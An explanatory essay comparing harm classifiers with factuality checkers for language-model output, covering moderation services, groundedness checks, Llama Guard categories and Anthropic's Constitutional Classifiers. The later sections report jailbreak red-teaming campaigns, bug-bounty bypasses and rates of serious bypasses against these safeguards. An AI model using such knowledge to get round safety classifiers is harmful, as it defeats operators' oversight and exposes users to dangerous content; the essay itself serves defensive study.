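# Why harm classifiers are easier to add to an AI system than factuality checkers

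## Two kinds of check on a language model's output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Nearly all companies that build chatbots, search assistants and customer-service tools on these models are concerned with two kinds of fault in the text. An answer may contain something the company does not allow, such as instructions for making a weapon, or it may state something false. Developers can run a separate check for either fault before a user reads the answer. The check for disallowed content is usually easier to add. In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, a non-technical introduction from the early days of ChatGPT, Anderson noted that filtering with a classifier needs no access to the language model's internals, but that classifiers in general cannot tell when the model is making things up.

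The *generator* is the language model whose answers a developer wants to check. An *external check* runs outside the generator and receives only its input and output text. A *policy* is a written statement of the content an operator forbids, and a *harm classifier* is a model that judges whether a prompt or answer breaks a policy. A *factuality checker* judges whether the claims in an answer are true. It looks for *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students' guesses on hard exam questions. Factuality checkers often work claim by claim. *JointCQ* (2025), for example, defines the task as turning a question and its answer into a list of factual claims, each labelled correct, hallucinated or unverifiable according to external evidence.

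### One answer on its way to a user

Suppose someone asks a financial assistant for Microsoft's revenue in 2023, and the generator replies that it was $500 billion. (Microsoft reported about $212 billion for that fiscal year.)

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of checks in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for language models. The service first checks the question against every policy the developer has configured, in parallel. If the question breaks one, the service discards the generator's work and sends the user a fixed message. If the question passes, the service checks the generator's answer against the policies too, then replaces it with a fixed message, masks sensitive information in it, or returns it unchanged.

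A harm classifier can work at both points. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a typical one, a free model that takes text or images and returns a yes-or-no flag, with a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories. These cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not falsehood. The $500 billion answer contains no threats or instructions for crime, so the classifier should pass it, which is the correct result for a harm check.

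A factuality checker would run on the model's output, alongside the harm classifier. Guardrails, OpenAI's toolkit for developers, includes roughly this kind of check as well as moderation. The $500 billion claim comes from OpenAI's documentation for the check, *Hallucination Detection*. The developer first uploads reference documents to a searchable store. For each answer, the check searches the store for material on the factual claims, and a language model judges whether the documents contradict or fail to support any of them. If the store contains Microsoft's annual report, the check should flag the $500 billion figure. Without the report, it should still flag that figure as unsupported, but it would also flag the correct figure of $212 billion.

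That makes it a *groundedness check*, which tests whether a supplied document supports an answer, regardless of whether the document is true. AWS offers one too. Its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* specifies that the check works only when the developer provides a reference source and the user's query. Both companies say these products catch hallucinations, so a customer could easily mistake them for tests of truth.

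### What makes a check easy to add

A check is easier to add if it needs only the text of the exchange, works with any generator, looks nothing up, runs quickly and cheaply, and returns a verdict the surrounding system can act on. Each of these properties is a matter of degree, and real products mix them.

Moderation is easy to add in most respects. In the Guardrails toolkit, OpenAI's moderation check is free and requires only an account key. Developers can attach AWS Bedrock's policy filters to any text or image model, or run them on a piece of text without calling a model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes external filters of this sort, including Meta's Llama Guard, as modular and easily updated, but notes that fixed categories and finite labelled data limit what they catch.

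Adding a harm classifier still involves some difficulties. If an application displays an answer word by word, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated. A refusal that discusses a harmful topic can trigger a flag, which is one reason OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocks. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers who have tuned thresholds to its scores may have to retune them.

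The hallucination check in the same toolkit also takes only text from the generator and returns a flag. But it is slower, costs more and has to look claims up in a document store. The developer has to build that store and pay for the searches. OpenAI timed the check on a store of fifteen financial filings from three companies. With the default model, half of the checks finished within 7.1 seconds and one in twenty took more than 43 seconds. GPT-5 mini judged the claims more accurately, but its median time was 23 seconds.

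A check can also be fast without being independent of the generator. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several ways of estimating whether an answer is correct. The simplest adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the generator assigned to the words of a claim. It added less than a tenth of a second to the 2.2 seconds taken to produce the answer, and it needed no further lookup. An external check, as defined above, can't use this method because it never receives those probabilities.

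### Recall, false positives and AUC

Most detectors give each item a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. *Recall* is the share of violations or errors that the detector catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it flags.

For example, a detector might score two bad answers 0.9 and 0.4, and four good ones 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches one of the bad answers and wrongly flags one of the good ones, for a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 100% at the same false positive rate. Raising it to 0.7 eliminates false positives, but recall drops back to 50%.

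The area under the curve (*AUC*) rates a detector without fixing a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a lesson from a machine-learning course, defines it as the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The six answers form eight pairs of one bad and one good answer. The bad answer at 0.9 outscores all four good ones and the bad answer at 0.4 outscores three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

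By coincidence, OpenAI reports almost the same figure, 0.876, for its hallucination check with the default model. The test set had 300 statements about the three companies, and the filings contradicted or did not support half of the statements. At the threshold that catches 80% of these, the check flags 120 statements correctly and about 29 supported statements wrongly. About 81% of its flags are therefore right, and its false positive rate is about 19%.

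### Whether a claim is true, supported or confident

People often merge three questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether a supplied document supports it, and whether the generator is confident of it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use an example to distinguish the first two. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

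Their remedy is to specify a *reference* for every such judgment, meaning whatever the claim is compared with, such as a document, a database, search results or a formal rule. Formally, a truth function T takes an input x and a claim c and returns true, false or unknown, relative to a reference world W and a rule P for settling conflicts between sources. An answer contains a hallucination if T returns false for at least one of its claims. The reply about Holmes is false if W is the passage and true if W is the real world. Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "hallucination", though. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and uses "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. In their survey *Large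 Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use the broader sense, which includes both false and unsupported statements.

A model's claims can be true without being supported by the documents it was given. Fadeeva and colleagues gave a small Llama model 76 questions, each with three passages from Wikipedia, and split its answers into 1,782 claims. A model with access to search labelled the claims, and people rechecked those it had marked false or unverifiable. They found that 91.0% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 37.3%, so at least 53.7% must have been true and unsupported. A perfect groundedness check, used as a test of truth, would wrongly flag all of these, for a false positive rate of at least 59% among the true claims. The experiment exaggerates the gap because the researchers told the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge.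 An assistant told to stick to its documents would show a smaller gap.

Support without truth also occurs. An answer can be grounded and still incorrect, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes, when the source is wrong or the model misreads it. Fadeeva and colleagues brought this about on purpose by rewriting half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors in dates, names and places. They write the relation between the two questions as

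P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported).

A groundedness check estimates P(supported) and leaves the two conditional probabilities open.

Confidence is a separate matter. It can mean the probabilities a generator computes for its words, or the number it outputs when asked how sure it is. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have the right knowledge. *HACK* (2025) tests for this by checking whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, gives a wrong answer to a natural prompt, and assigns that answer a certainty above a set threshold.

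A language model's stated confidence can be worse than guessing at separating correct answers from invented ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and found AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36. The models usually reported more confidence in an invention than in a correct answer. Reversing the scores would in principle give AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72, so they carried some information in that experiment, but it is doubtful that the reversal would work elsewhere. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek configuration gave nearly the same average confidence for correct and hallucinated answers, so reversing its scores would help little.

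### The argument in five premises

The case that harm classifiers are easier to add than factuality checkers runs as follows.

1. One can mostly tell from the exchange and the policy whether an answer breaks the policy.
2. One usually cannot tell from the text whether a claim is true.
3. Violations share patterns that labelled examples teach, and arbitrary facts do not.
4. A factuality checker must therefore get information from somewhere else.
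5. Each source of that information adds cost, delay or dependence on a particular model.

Premises 1 and 2 concern what the text alone shows. The wording of a phrase like "how to shoplift" is enough to place it in OpenAI's category for illicit advice. A sentence that puts Microsoft's revenue at $212 billion has the same form as one that puts it at $500 billion, so the text doesn't show which is true. The premises include the words "mostly" and "usually" because there are exceptions. Whether advice about a drug dose is dangerous depends on pharmacology, and anyone can check a sum without outside information.

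OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a training set that combines real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples. Labelled examples of shoplifting advice help a harm classifier recognise new ones because such advice tends to be similar. Factuality checkers benefit less from labelled examples, since knowing Microsoft's revenue doesn't help a checker verify a claim about Ford's.

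Premise 4 depends on both premise 2 and premise 3. Even if the text does not settle whether a claim is true, a checker might have learned the answer in training. Premise 3 only partly rules this out, because a checker may itself be a large language model that has stored many facts and can check claims against them. How many facts a checker can store also matters for *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train another model towards high scores or select the best of several answers. A developer may want one reward model to score both safety and factual accuracy.

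Alansari and Luqman sort detection methods into five families, each with a weakness. *Retrieval* methods fetch documents that bear on a claim from a collection or the web. Their accuracy depends on the quality of the material they find, and search-based pipelines add considerable complexity. Comparing repeated answers to the same question requires no documents, but the language model has to run several times, and the comparison misses subtle factual errors. Methods based on the model's uncertainty often miss errors made with confidence. Detectors trained on examples need high-quality labels. Methods that compare numerical representations of meaning can lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little data.

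Other methods use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Developers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read some property from them. Mason and Anand point out that the standard interface to a language model returns only the final text. A developer who uses a model through such an interface cannot attach a probe to it, and would have to run the answer through a second model whose activations are accessible.

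## What the text of an answer can and cannot settle

Two short biographies of a botanist could match word for word, except that one gives her birth date as 3 May 1851 and the other as 3 May 1854. If one of the dates is right, a reader who knows nothing else about her can't tell which, because both fit the rest of the text equally well.

The same holds for any checker that sees only the text. Its verdict on each biography depends only on the words, so it stays the same whether the true year is 1851 or 1854, even though the correct verdicts are reversed. A checker that accepts only the 1851 version is right about both texts if the true year is 1851 and wrong about both if it is 1854. A checker that accepts both, or rejects both, gets one text right either way. If nothing in the text indicates which year is correct, every strategy averages 50% accuracy, and the AUC is 0.5. More training helps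 only if it teaches the checker something about the botanist.

A similar swap turns the threat "Come to work tomorrow and I'll shoot you" into "Come to work tomorrow and I'll help you". This changes the verdict, and the checker has the changed word in its input. Replacing a slur with a neutral name for the same group has the same effect. Whether the first sentence breaks a rule against threats doesn't depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the speaker owns a gun. A harm verdict of this kind depends on the text and the policy, whereas the truth of a claim depends partly on facts about the world.

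### Reversed statements in news articles

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran a test similar to the two biographies, using real news. They took New York Times articles and reversed a few statements in each by deleting "not" or "no", or by inserting one where a small language model rated the addition plausible. They then trained a detector to tell the altered articles from the originals. With two changes per article, its accuracy was 53%, close to chance. With six or ten changes, it was 65%.

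When the detector was trained to recognise machine-written text instead, it reached about 95% accuracy, even when only the last sentence of a human-written article came from a machine. Its trouble with false statements was therefore not simply due to a weak detector. Style was a much more reliable guide to who had written a sentence than to whether it was true.

In a second test, a language model added one answer to a question about a CNN article, and people labelled the answers true or false. The detector scored 71%, partly because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, it scored 62%. One volunteer doing the same task had an F1 score of 0.68, and another, who could look things up, had 0.84. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) With one person in each condition, the gap is only suggestive, but its direction is consistent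 with premise 2.

Some falsehoods can be found from the text alone. One altered article calls a statute federal law and later has a senator insist that it is "not federal law". Contradictions like this may explain why the detector did better with more reversals. If both biographies added that the botanist died in June 1920 aged 69, the 1854 version would contradict itself, and a reader would know that it contained a mistake, though the mistake could be the age. Arithmetic errors are even easier to find, because anyone can recompute 17 × 24 and see that 418 should be 408. But a biography can be consistent throughout and still have every date wrong.

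A modern language model might beat the 2019 detector, partly because it has knowledge from outside the text it is checking. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats the use of this knowledge alone as a fact-checking method and tests it on nine datasets, some of them about little-known subjects. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), however, the small model Qwen3-4B judged only 52.0% of claims correctly without evidence, on a dataset with four possible verdicts. The full ClaimCheck system, which uses the same model and searches the web, reached 76.4%.

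A factuality checker can also fail by flagging too many true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports how GPT-5.4 mini scored claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 92% of the false or mostly false claims but cleared only 52% of the true or mostly true ones, while a larger version cleared 66% of them.

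### Llama Guard's factual categories

Llama Guard, Meta's family of harm classifiers, has both kinds of rule. It labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* give the same fourteen categories for versions 3 and 4. Six cover answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" something, such as violent crime, self-harm or weapons of mass destruction. The hate category covers text that demeans people for characteristics such as race or disability, and the sexual content category covers erotica. A reader can usually apply these rules using only the text.

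Two categories depend on falsehood by definition. Defamation covers answers that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". The elections category covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems, including when, where and how to vote. A third, intellectual property, depends on who holds the rights to a text. According to both model cards, these three may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and the cards recommend "more complex systems" for applications highly sensitive to them. Privacy arguably belongs with them, because a phone number doesn't show whether it is already public.

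Defamation raises the same problem as the two biographies, with more at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, describes a suit against Meta by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that the company's Llama model generated a false statement that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and been arrested. The same statement is true of more than a thousand other people. A classifier given only the statement can detect that it would damage someone's reputation, but not whether it is false.

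Two sets of results from Meta contradict the natural inference that Llama Guard does worst on its factual categories. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 by category for a version that also accepts images. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much the text-only version reduced violations by a Llama 3 model when used to filter its answers.

| Category | Needs outside facts, according to Meta | F1, Chi and colleagues | Violations removed, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
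|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | | 0.995 | 0% |
| Defamation | Yes | 0.967 | 100% |
| Elections | Yes | 0.957 | 100% |
| Sexual content | | 0.947 | 100% |
| Non-violent crimes | | 0.917 | 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | | 0.911 | 31% |
| Hate | | 0.894 | 82% |
| Intellectual property | Yes | 0.849 | 100% |
| Privacy | | 0.847 | 60% |
| Violent crimes | | 0.839 | 53% |
| Sex-related crimes | | 0.797 | 75% |
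| Specialised advice | | 0.764 | 70% |
| Child sexual exploitation | | 0.698 | 47% |

The three factual categories have a mean F1 of 0.92, against 0.86 for the other ten, and the filter removed every violation in all three. (The 0% for weapons may only mean that there were no violations to remove.)

The most likely explanation is that a classifier can score well on the tests by recognising the form of a violation. Chi and colleagues built the training data by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to make Meta's own models produce violating answers. People or a larger Llama model then labelled the examples. If the test set was built the same way, a typical defamation example is a lurid accusation against a named person, and a typical safe example is a refusal or something bland. A classifier can separate those without checking whether any accusation is true.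 The filter results are also incomplete, because Meta gives the rise in false refusals only for all categories together. A filter that blocked every accusation, true or false, would remove 100% of defamation too. A better test would include the same accusation against two people, one guilty and one innocent.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, came closer to that. They turned 440 claims that fact-checkers had found false into requests for news articles, with slots for a country, city or politician. They filled the slots for 195 countries, and nearly all the resulting requests were for articles making false claims. In English, the first two versions of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the requests, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the new defamation category. In Igbo, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 9.1%.

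Many of the false claims fit no category. One request is for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration, which doesn't defame anyone or misstate a voting rule. Another template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country. The claim was true of Ghana in July 2022 but would be false of Norway, even though the two requests differ only in the country's name. The experiment ran Llama Guard only on the false claims, so it can't show whether the classifier would have flagged true ones less often.

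The table also shows that a rule can be hard to apply even when the text contains everything needed to apply it. OpenAI's moderation model, which has no factual categories, has a similar spread in scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, though such scores partly depend on how common violations are in the test data. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur but can be judged from its text alone. The language model OLMo-2-7B plainly misread it and let it pass, while two others flagged it.

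### Wrong recipes, medical advice and satire

Suppose an answer gives instructions for a bomb, but one wrong temperature would keep the bomb from going off. A harm classifier will very probably flag the answer anyway. OpenAI's category for illicit advice doesn't require the advice to work. The word "enable" in Llama Guard's rules is more ambiguous, since a recipe that fails doesn't enable anyone to build a bomb. Still, an operator has good reason to block the answer, because the reader might correct the mistake or get hurt. The classifier lacks the chemistry knowledge to catch the error, just as the birth-date checker lacks knowledge of botanists, but that matters little here.

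Policy writers can also deliberately write rules that don't depend on an answer's accuracy. Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to flag any answer that tries to identify a real person in a photograph, whether the identification is right or wrong.

Advice that is harmful only when it is wrong is harder to classify. It is ordinary to tell an adult to take 1 gram of paracetamol, but taking 10 grams at once could destroy their liver. Sentences recommending the two doses have the same form, so telling them apart requires knowledge of pharmacology. Llama Guard mostly avoids the problem because its specialised advice category covers medical, financial and legal advice whether or not it is correct. As a result, a developer who turns the category on also blocks good advice.

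Chatbots don't follow such a strict rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often a range of models declined requests in each of Llama Guard's categories. The models declined about 95% of requests involving violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice, and GPT-4o declined only 20% of the advice requests. A developer who wants to allow only correct medical advice needs a check that draws on medical knowledge. Llama Guard's own definition of specialised advice also requires outside knowledge, because it includes answers that present dangerous activities or objects as safe, and the text of an answer can't establish whether a particular mushroom is dangerous.

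When an answer quotes harmful language, the surrounding text often shows whether the quotation is acceptable. Microsoft's content filter has a "safe" level for violent or hateful terms in journalistic, scientific or medical contexts. Satire is harder to judge. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that read a policy at run time, includes several defamation scenarios. In one, a user wants a roast of a public figure that mixes jokes with factual claims. In another, a user wants a realistic press release about a politician's invented scandal. A policy could specify how clearly such a text must signal that it is a joke. In a third, a user wants an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips, and the verdict depends on whether the tips are true.

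### Misinformation as a moderation category

Some major moderation services, including OpenAI's, leave out misinformation. Microsoft's *Harm categories* lists only four categories for its Azure service: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists groundedness detection as a separate feature.

Some research classifiers include misinformation. *GLiGuard* (2026) has a category for "demonstrably false claims presented as fact", but the category does not supply the facts needed to identify such claims. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades misinformation mostly by purpose and attitude. It rates educational discussion of conspiracy theories as low risk and text that endorses them as extreme risk. A classifier can detect endorsement from the text, but it needs prior information about which theories are false.

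In *Misinformation*, a policy for its social networks, Meta says it can specify the hateful or violent content it prohibits, and that even people who disagree with those rules can follow them. But it considers a comprehensive list of misinformation impossible, because the world keeps changing and people have different information about it. Meta adds that a blanket ban would be unenforceable, "as we don't have perfect access to information".

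Meta has nonetheless written a partial list of vaccine claims it removes, such as that vaccines cause autism or that vitamin C works as well as vaccines. A classifier can match posts against this list without judging the medical claims, because public health authorities have already judged them. But people have to maintain the list and its exceptions. For example, Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine doesn't prevent polio but leaves up the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine doesn't prevent infection. The policy's change log has eleven dated entries between July 2023 and April 2025. For a rumour about a civil conflict, Meta may ask human rights organisations on the ground. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes a similar arrangement, in which Meta predicts which posts are misinformation and outside fact-checkers give the verdict.

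The omission matters because factual errors cause much of the trouble that companies have with chatbots. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 well-documented conversations. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at over a third of incidents. When they ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, OpenAI's flagged 8 of the 68 and Azure's flagged 33. They attribute the misses partly to the lack of any ground truth to check claims against.

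Their other result is hard to reconcile with premise 2. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the hazards but no reference documents, flagged 61 of the 68 conversations and wrongly flagged only 5 of the corrected versions. The model's stored knowledge probably helped, because the failures had been publicised and some involved very well-known facts, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay claimed that the Holocaust was made up. The scores also combine all ten hazards, so we can't tell from them how many purely factual errors GPT-4o caught.

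### Context and contested values

Premise 1 is also open to objection, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking, what came earlier in the conversation and values on which people disagree. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", where the right verdict depends on which object the user means. Le Jeune and colleagues found that many moderation systems can't follow a problem that develops over several messages.

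People also disagree about the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 cases in which its classifier and a benchmark differed. Where the benchmark called a text harmful and the classifier called it safe, the developers sided with their classifier 77% of the time. They had an interest in doing so, but where the benchmark called a text safe and the classifier called it harmful, they sided with the classifier only 3% of the time. *GLiGuard* also describes safety labels as inherently subjective.

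Developers can often supply context to a harm classifier as text. Meta's prompt format for Llama Guard, for example, includes the user's message with the answer under review, and a developer could add that the service is for hospital staff.

The second is that an operator can settle a dispute about values by decision. For example, the operator can write a rule on whether a chatbot may roast politicians, and that rule then determines the classifier's correct answer. Developers can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions in the prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026) goes further and judges text against a written policy that developers can replace without retraining the model. Once the rules are fixed, moderation becomes what *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) calls "a bounded labeling decision". An operator cannot settle the botanist's birth date this way, because writing 1854 into a policy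 would not change when she was born.

The first reply is weaker than the second because supplied context may itself be a factual claim. A user who asks about lethal doses and says she is a nurse may not be one, and the classifier can't check this from the conversation. The operator can verify users' jobs when they sign up, or disregard such statements and accept turning away some real nurses.

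## How harm classifiers are built, reused and fail

Once an operator has written its rules, it needs a model to apply them to every message. Anthropic built one to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even to people who use jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly full account of how it was built. Meta trains Llama Guard in much the same way.

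### From a written policy to a working classifier

Building a harm classifier starts with a policy. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution, and it lists both forbidden and permitted content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allows lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. Including permitted content reduces wrongful refusals, because a classifier trained only on violations might learn to flag anything about chemistry.

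A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes questions for every heading in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers specify which kind of answer they want, so each one is already labeled and nobody has to look anything up. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the remaining examples to produce more, then add jailbreaks written by a model and harmless questions from contractors.

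For Llama Guard 3, Meta collected answers that its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave to a public set of prompts, then added examples from people and language models. To limit false positives, it included harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse. For misuse of code-running tools, it focused on safe examples that come close to breaking the rule.

Developers then fine-tune a language model on the examples, which means continuing its training on this narrower task. Llama Guard learns to write "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word supplies its score. Anthropic's answer classifier instead gives a score after every token, the word or word fragment that a generator adds at each step. Let p_t be the score after t tokens of an answer that has T tokens in all, and let y be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training minimises

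λ × L_text + loss(y, p_1) + loss(y, p_2) + … + loss(y, p_T).

Here loss(y, p) is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. L_text measures how badly the model predicts the text, and λ sets the weight of that term. Because y describes the whole answer, the classifier learns to estimate from the opening words whether the answer will be harmful. The system can therefore stop an answer partway through, whereas OpenAI's moderation scores come only after the answer is complete.

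Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false flags. The system could wrongly flag at most 5% of WildChat's single questions. Compared with the unguarded model, it could also wrongly flag at most 0.5% more of WildChat's longer conversations and at most 5% more of OR-Bench's requests.

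An operator can screen prompts, answers or both. If only answers are screened, the generator can still respond safely to a harmful prompt. In some of Meta's tests, screening prompts removed more violations than screening answers but also raised refusals more, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Hugging Face's copy of Meta's documentation for that model.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In automated tests, the chemical weapons version refused more than 95% of jailbreaks of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% for Claude alone. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. A larger Claude model that Sharma and colleagues had only instructed to act as a classifier needed more computation and refused more.

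Human testers attacked a different version. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude answer ten questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the same, broader weapons policy, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure therefore applies to a narrower policy and to a system that human testers had not attacked. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak of the first generation.

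### A probe on all traffic and a classifier on the rest

The first system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An answer such as "Yes, about twice that amount" could refer to cake flour or a restricted chemical, and a classifier that receives only the answer can't tell which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that processes the answer together with its prompt and updates its score as the answer grows.

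Other classifiers also benefit from context. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 classifiers and found that most did better on conversations than on single messages. Excluding five very weak systems, 12 of the remaining 14 did better on conversations when the requests were about code, and 13 did when they were about cybersecurity.

Reading both sides of the exchange increased the compute needed for screening by 50%, so Cunningham and colleagues tried to run the full classifier less often. They first put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one only passes suspicious exchanges to the full classifier and doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final system, a probe on the generator's activations does this first screening.

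The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. The generator has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They calculate that a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

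Training the probe raises a difficulty with labels. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a label for the whole answer tells the probe that those sentences are harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_T)],

where z_t is the probe's score before conversion into a probability, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't dominate. If an answer had only three positions, with scores of −4, −3 and 3, the last would get 99.7% of the weight. The probe could then treat the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

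If the probe's score passes a threshold, the final system sends the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. It uses both because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, and together they caught more jailbreaks than either did alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a bypass as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

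| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations ended in a flag. Anthropic estimates that running the system on traffic to another of its models, Claude Opus 4.0, would add roughly 1% to the computation.

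The probe can't account for most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic presents as an improvement on the original system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Updated models, training data and thresholds may explain more of the fall.

The security results rest on a small number of successful attacks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They still found one serious bypass, but no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses, so luck could explain some of the difference.

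The probe also makes this system only partly external, because it reads the generator's activations. In the table, the design with two external classifiers reads only text and has about eight times the overhead of the one with the probe, which suggests an overhead of roughly 8%. Its rate of serious bypasses was somewhat higher, but both rates come from a handful of cases. Access to activations thus mainly reduces overhead here, and a developer without it can still build a harm classifier that works.

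### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A conventional classifier infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy itself, so changing a rule requires more training (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take the policy as part of their input. They write out their reasoning about whether a text breaks the policy and then give a verdict.

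A gaming forum could use it to enforce a rule against posts about cheating, and revise the rule the same afternoon. OpenAI's other example, a site that screens out fake reviews, is harder because the text can show that a review looks fake but not whether its author bought the product.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a more general OpenAI model, and 32.5% for the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make gpt-oss-safeguard.

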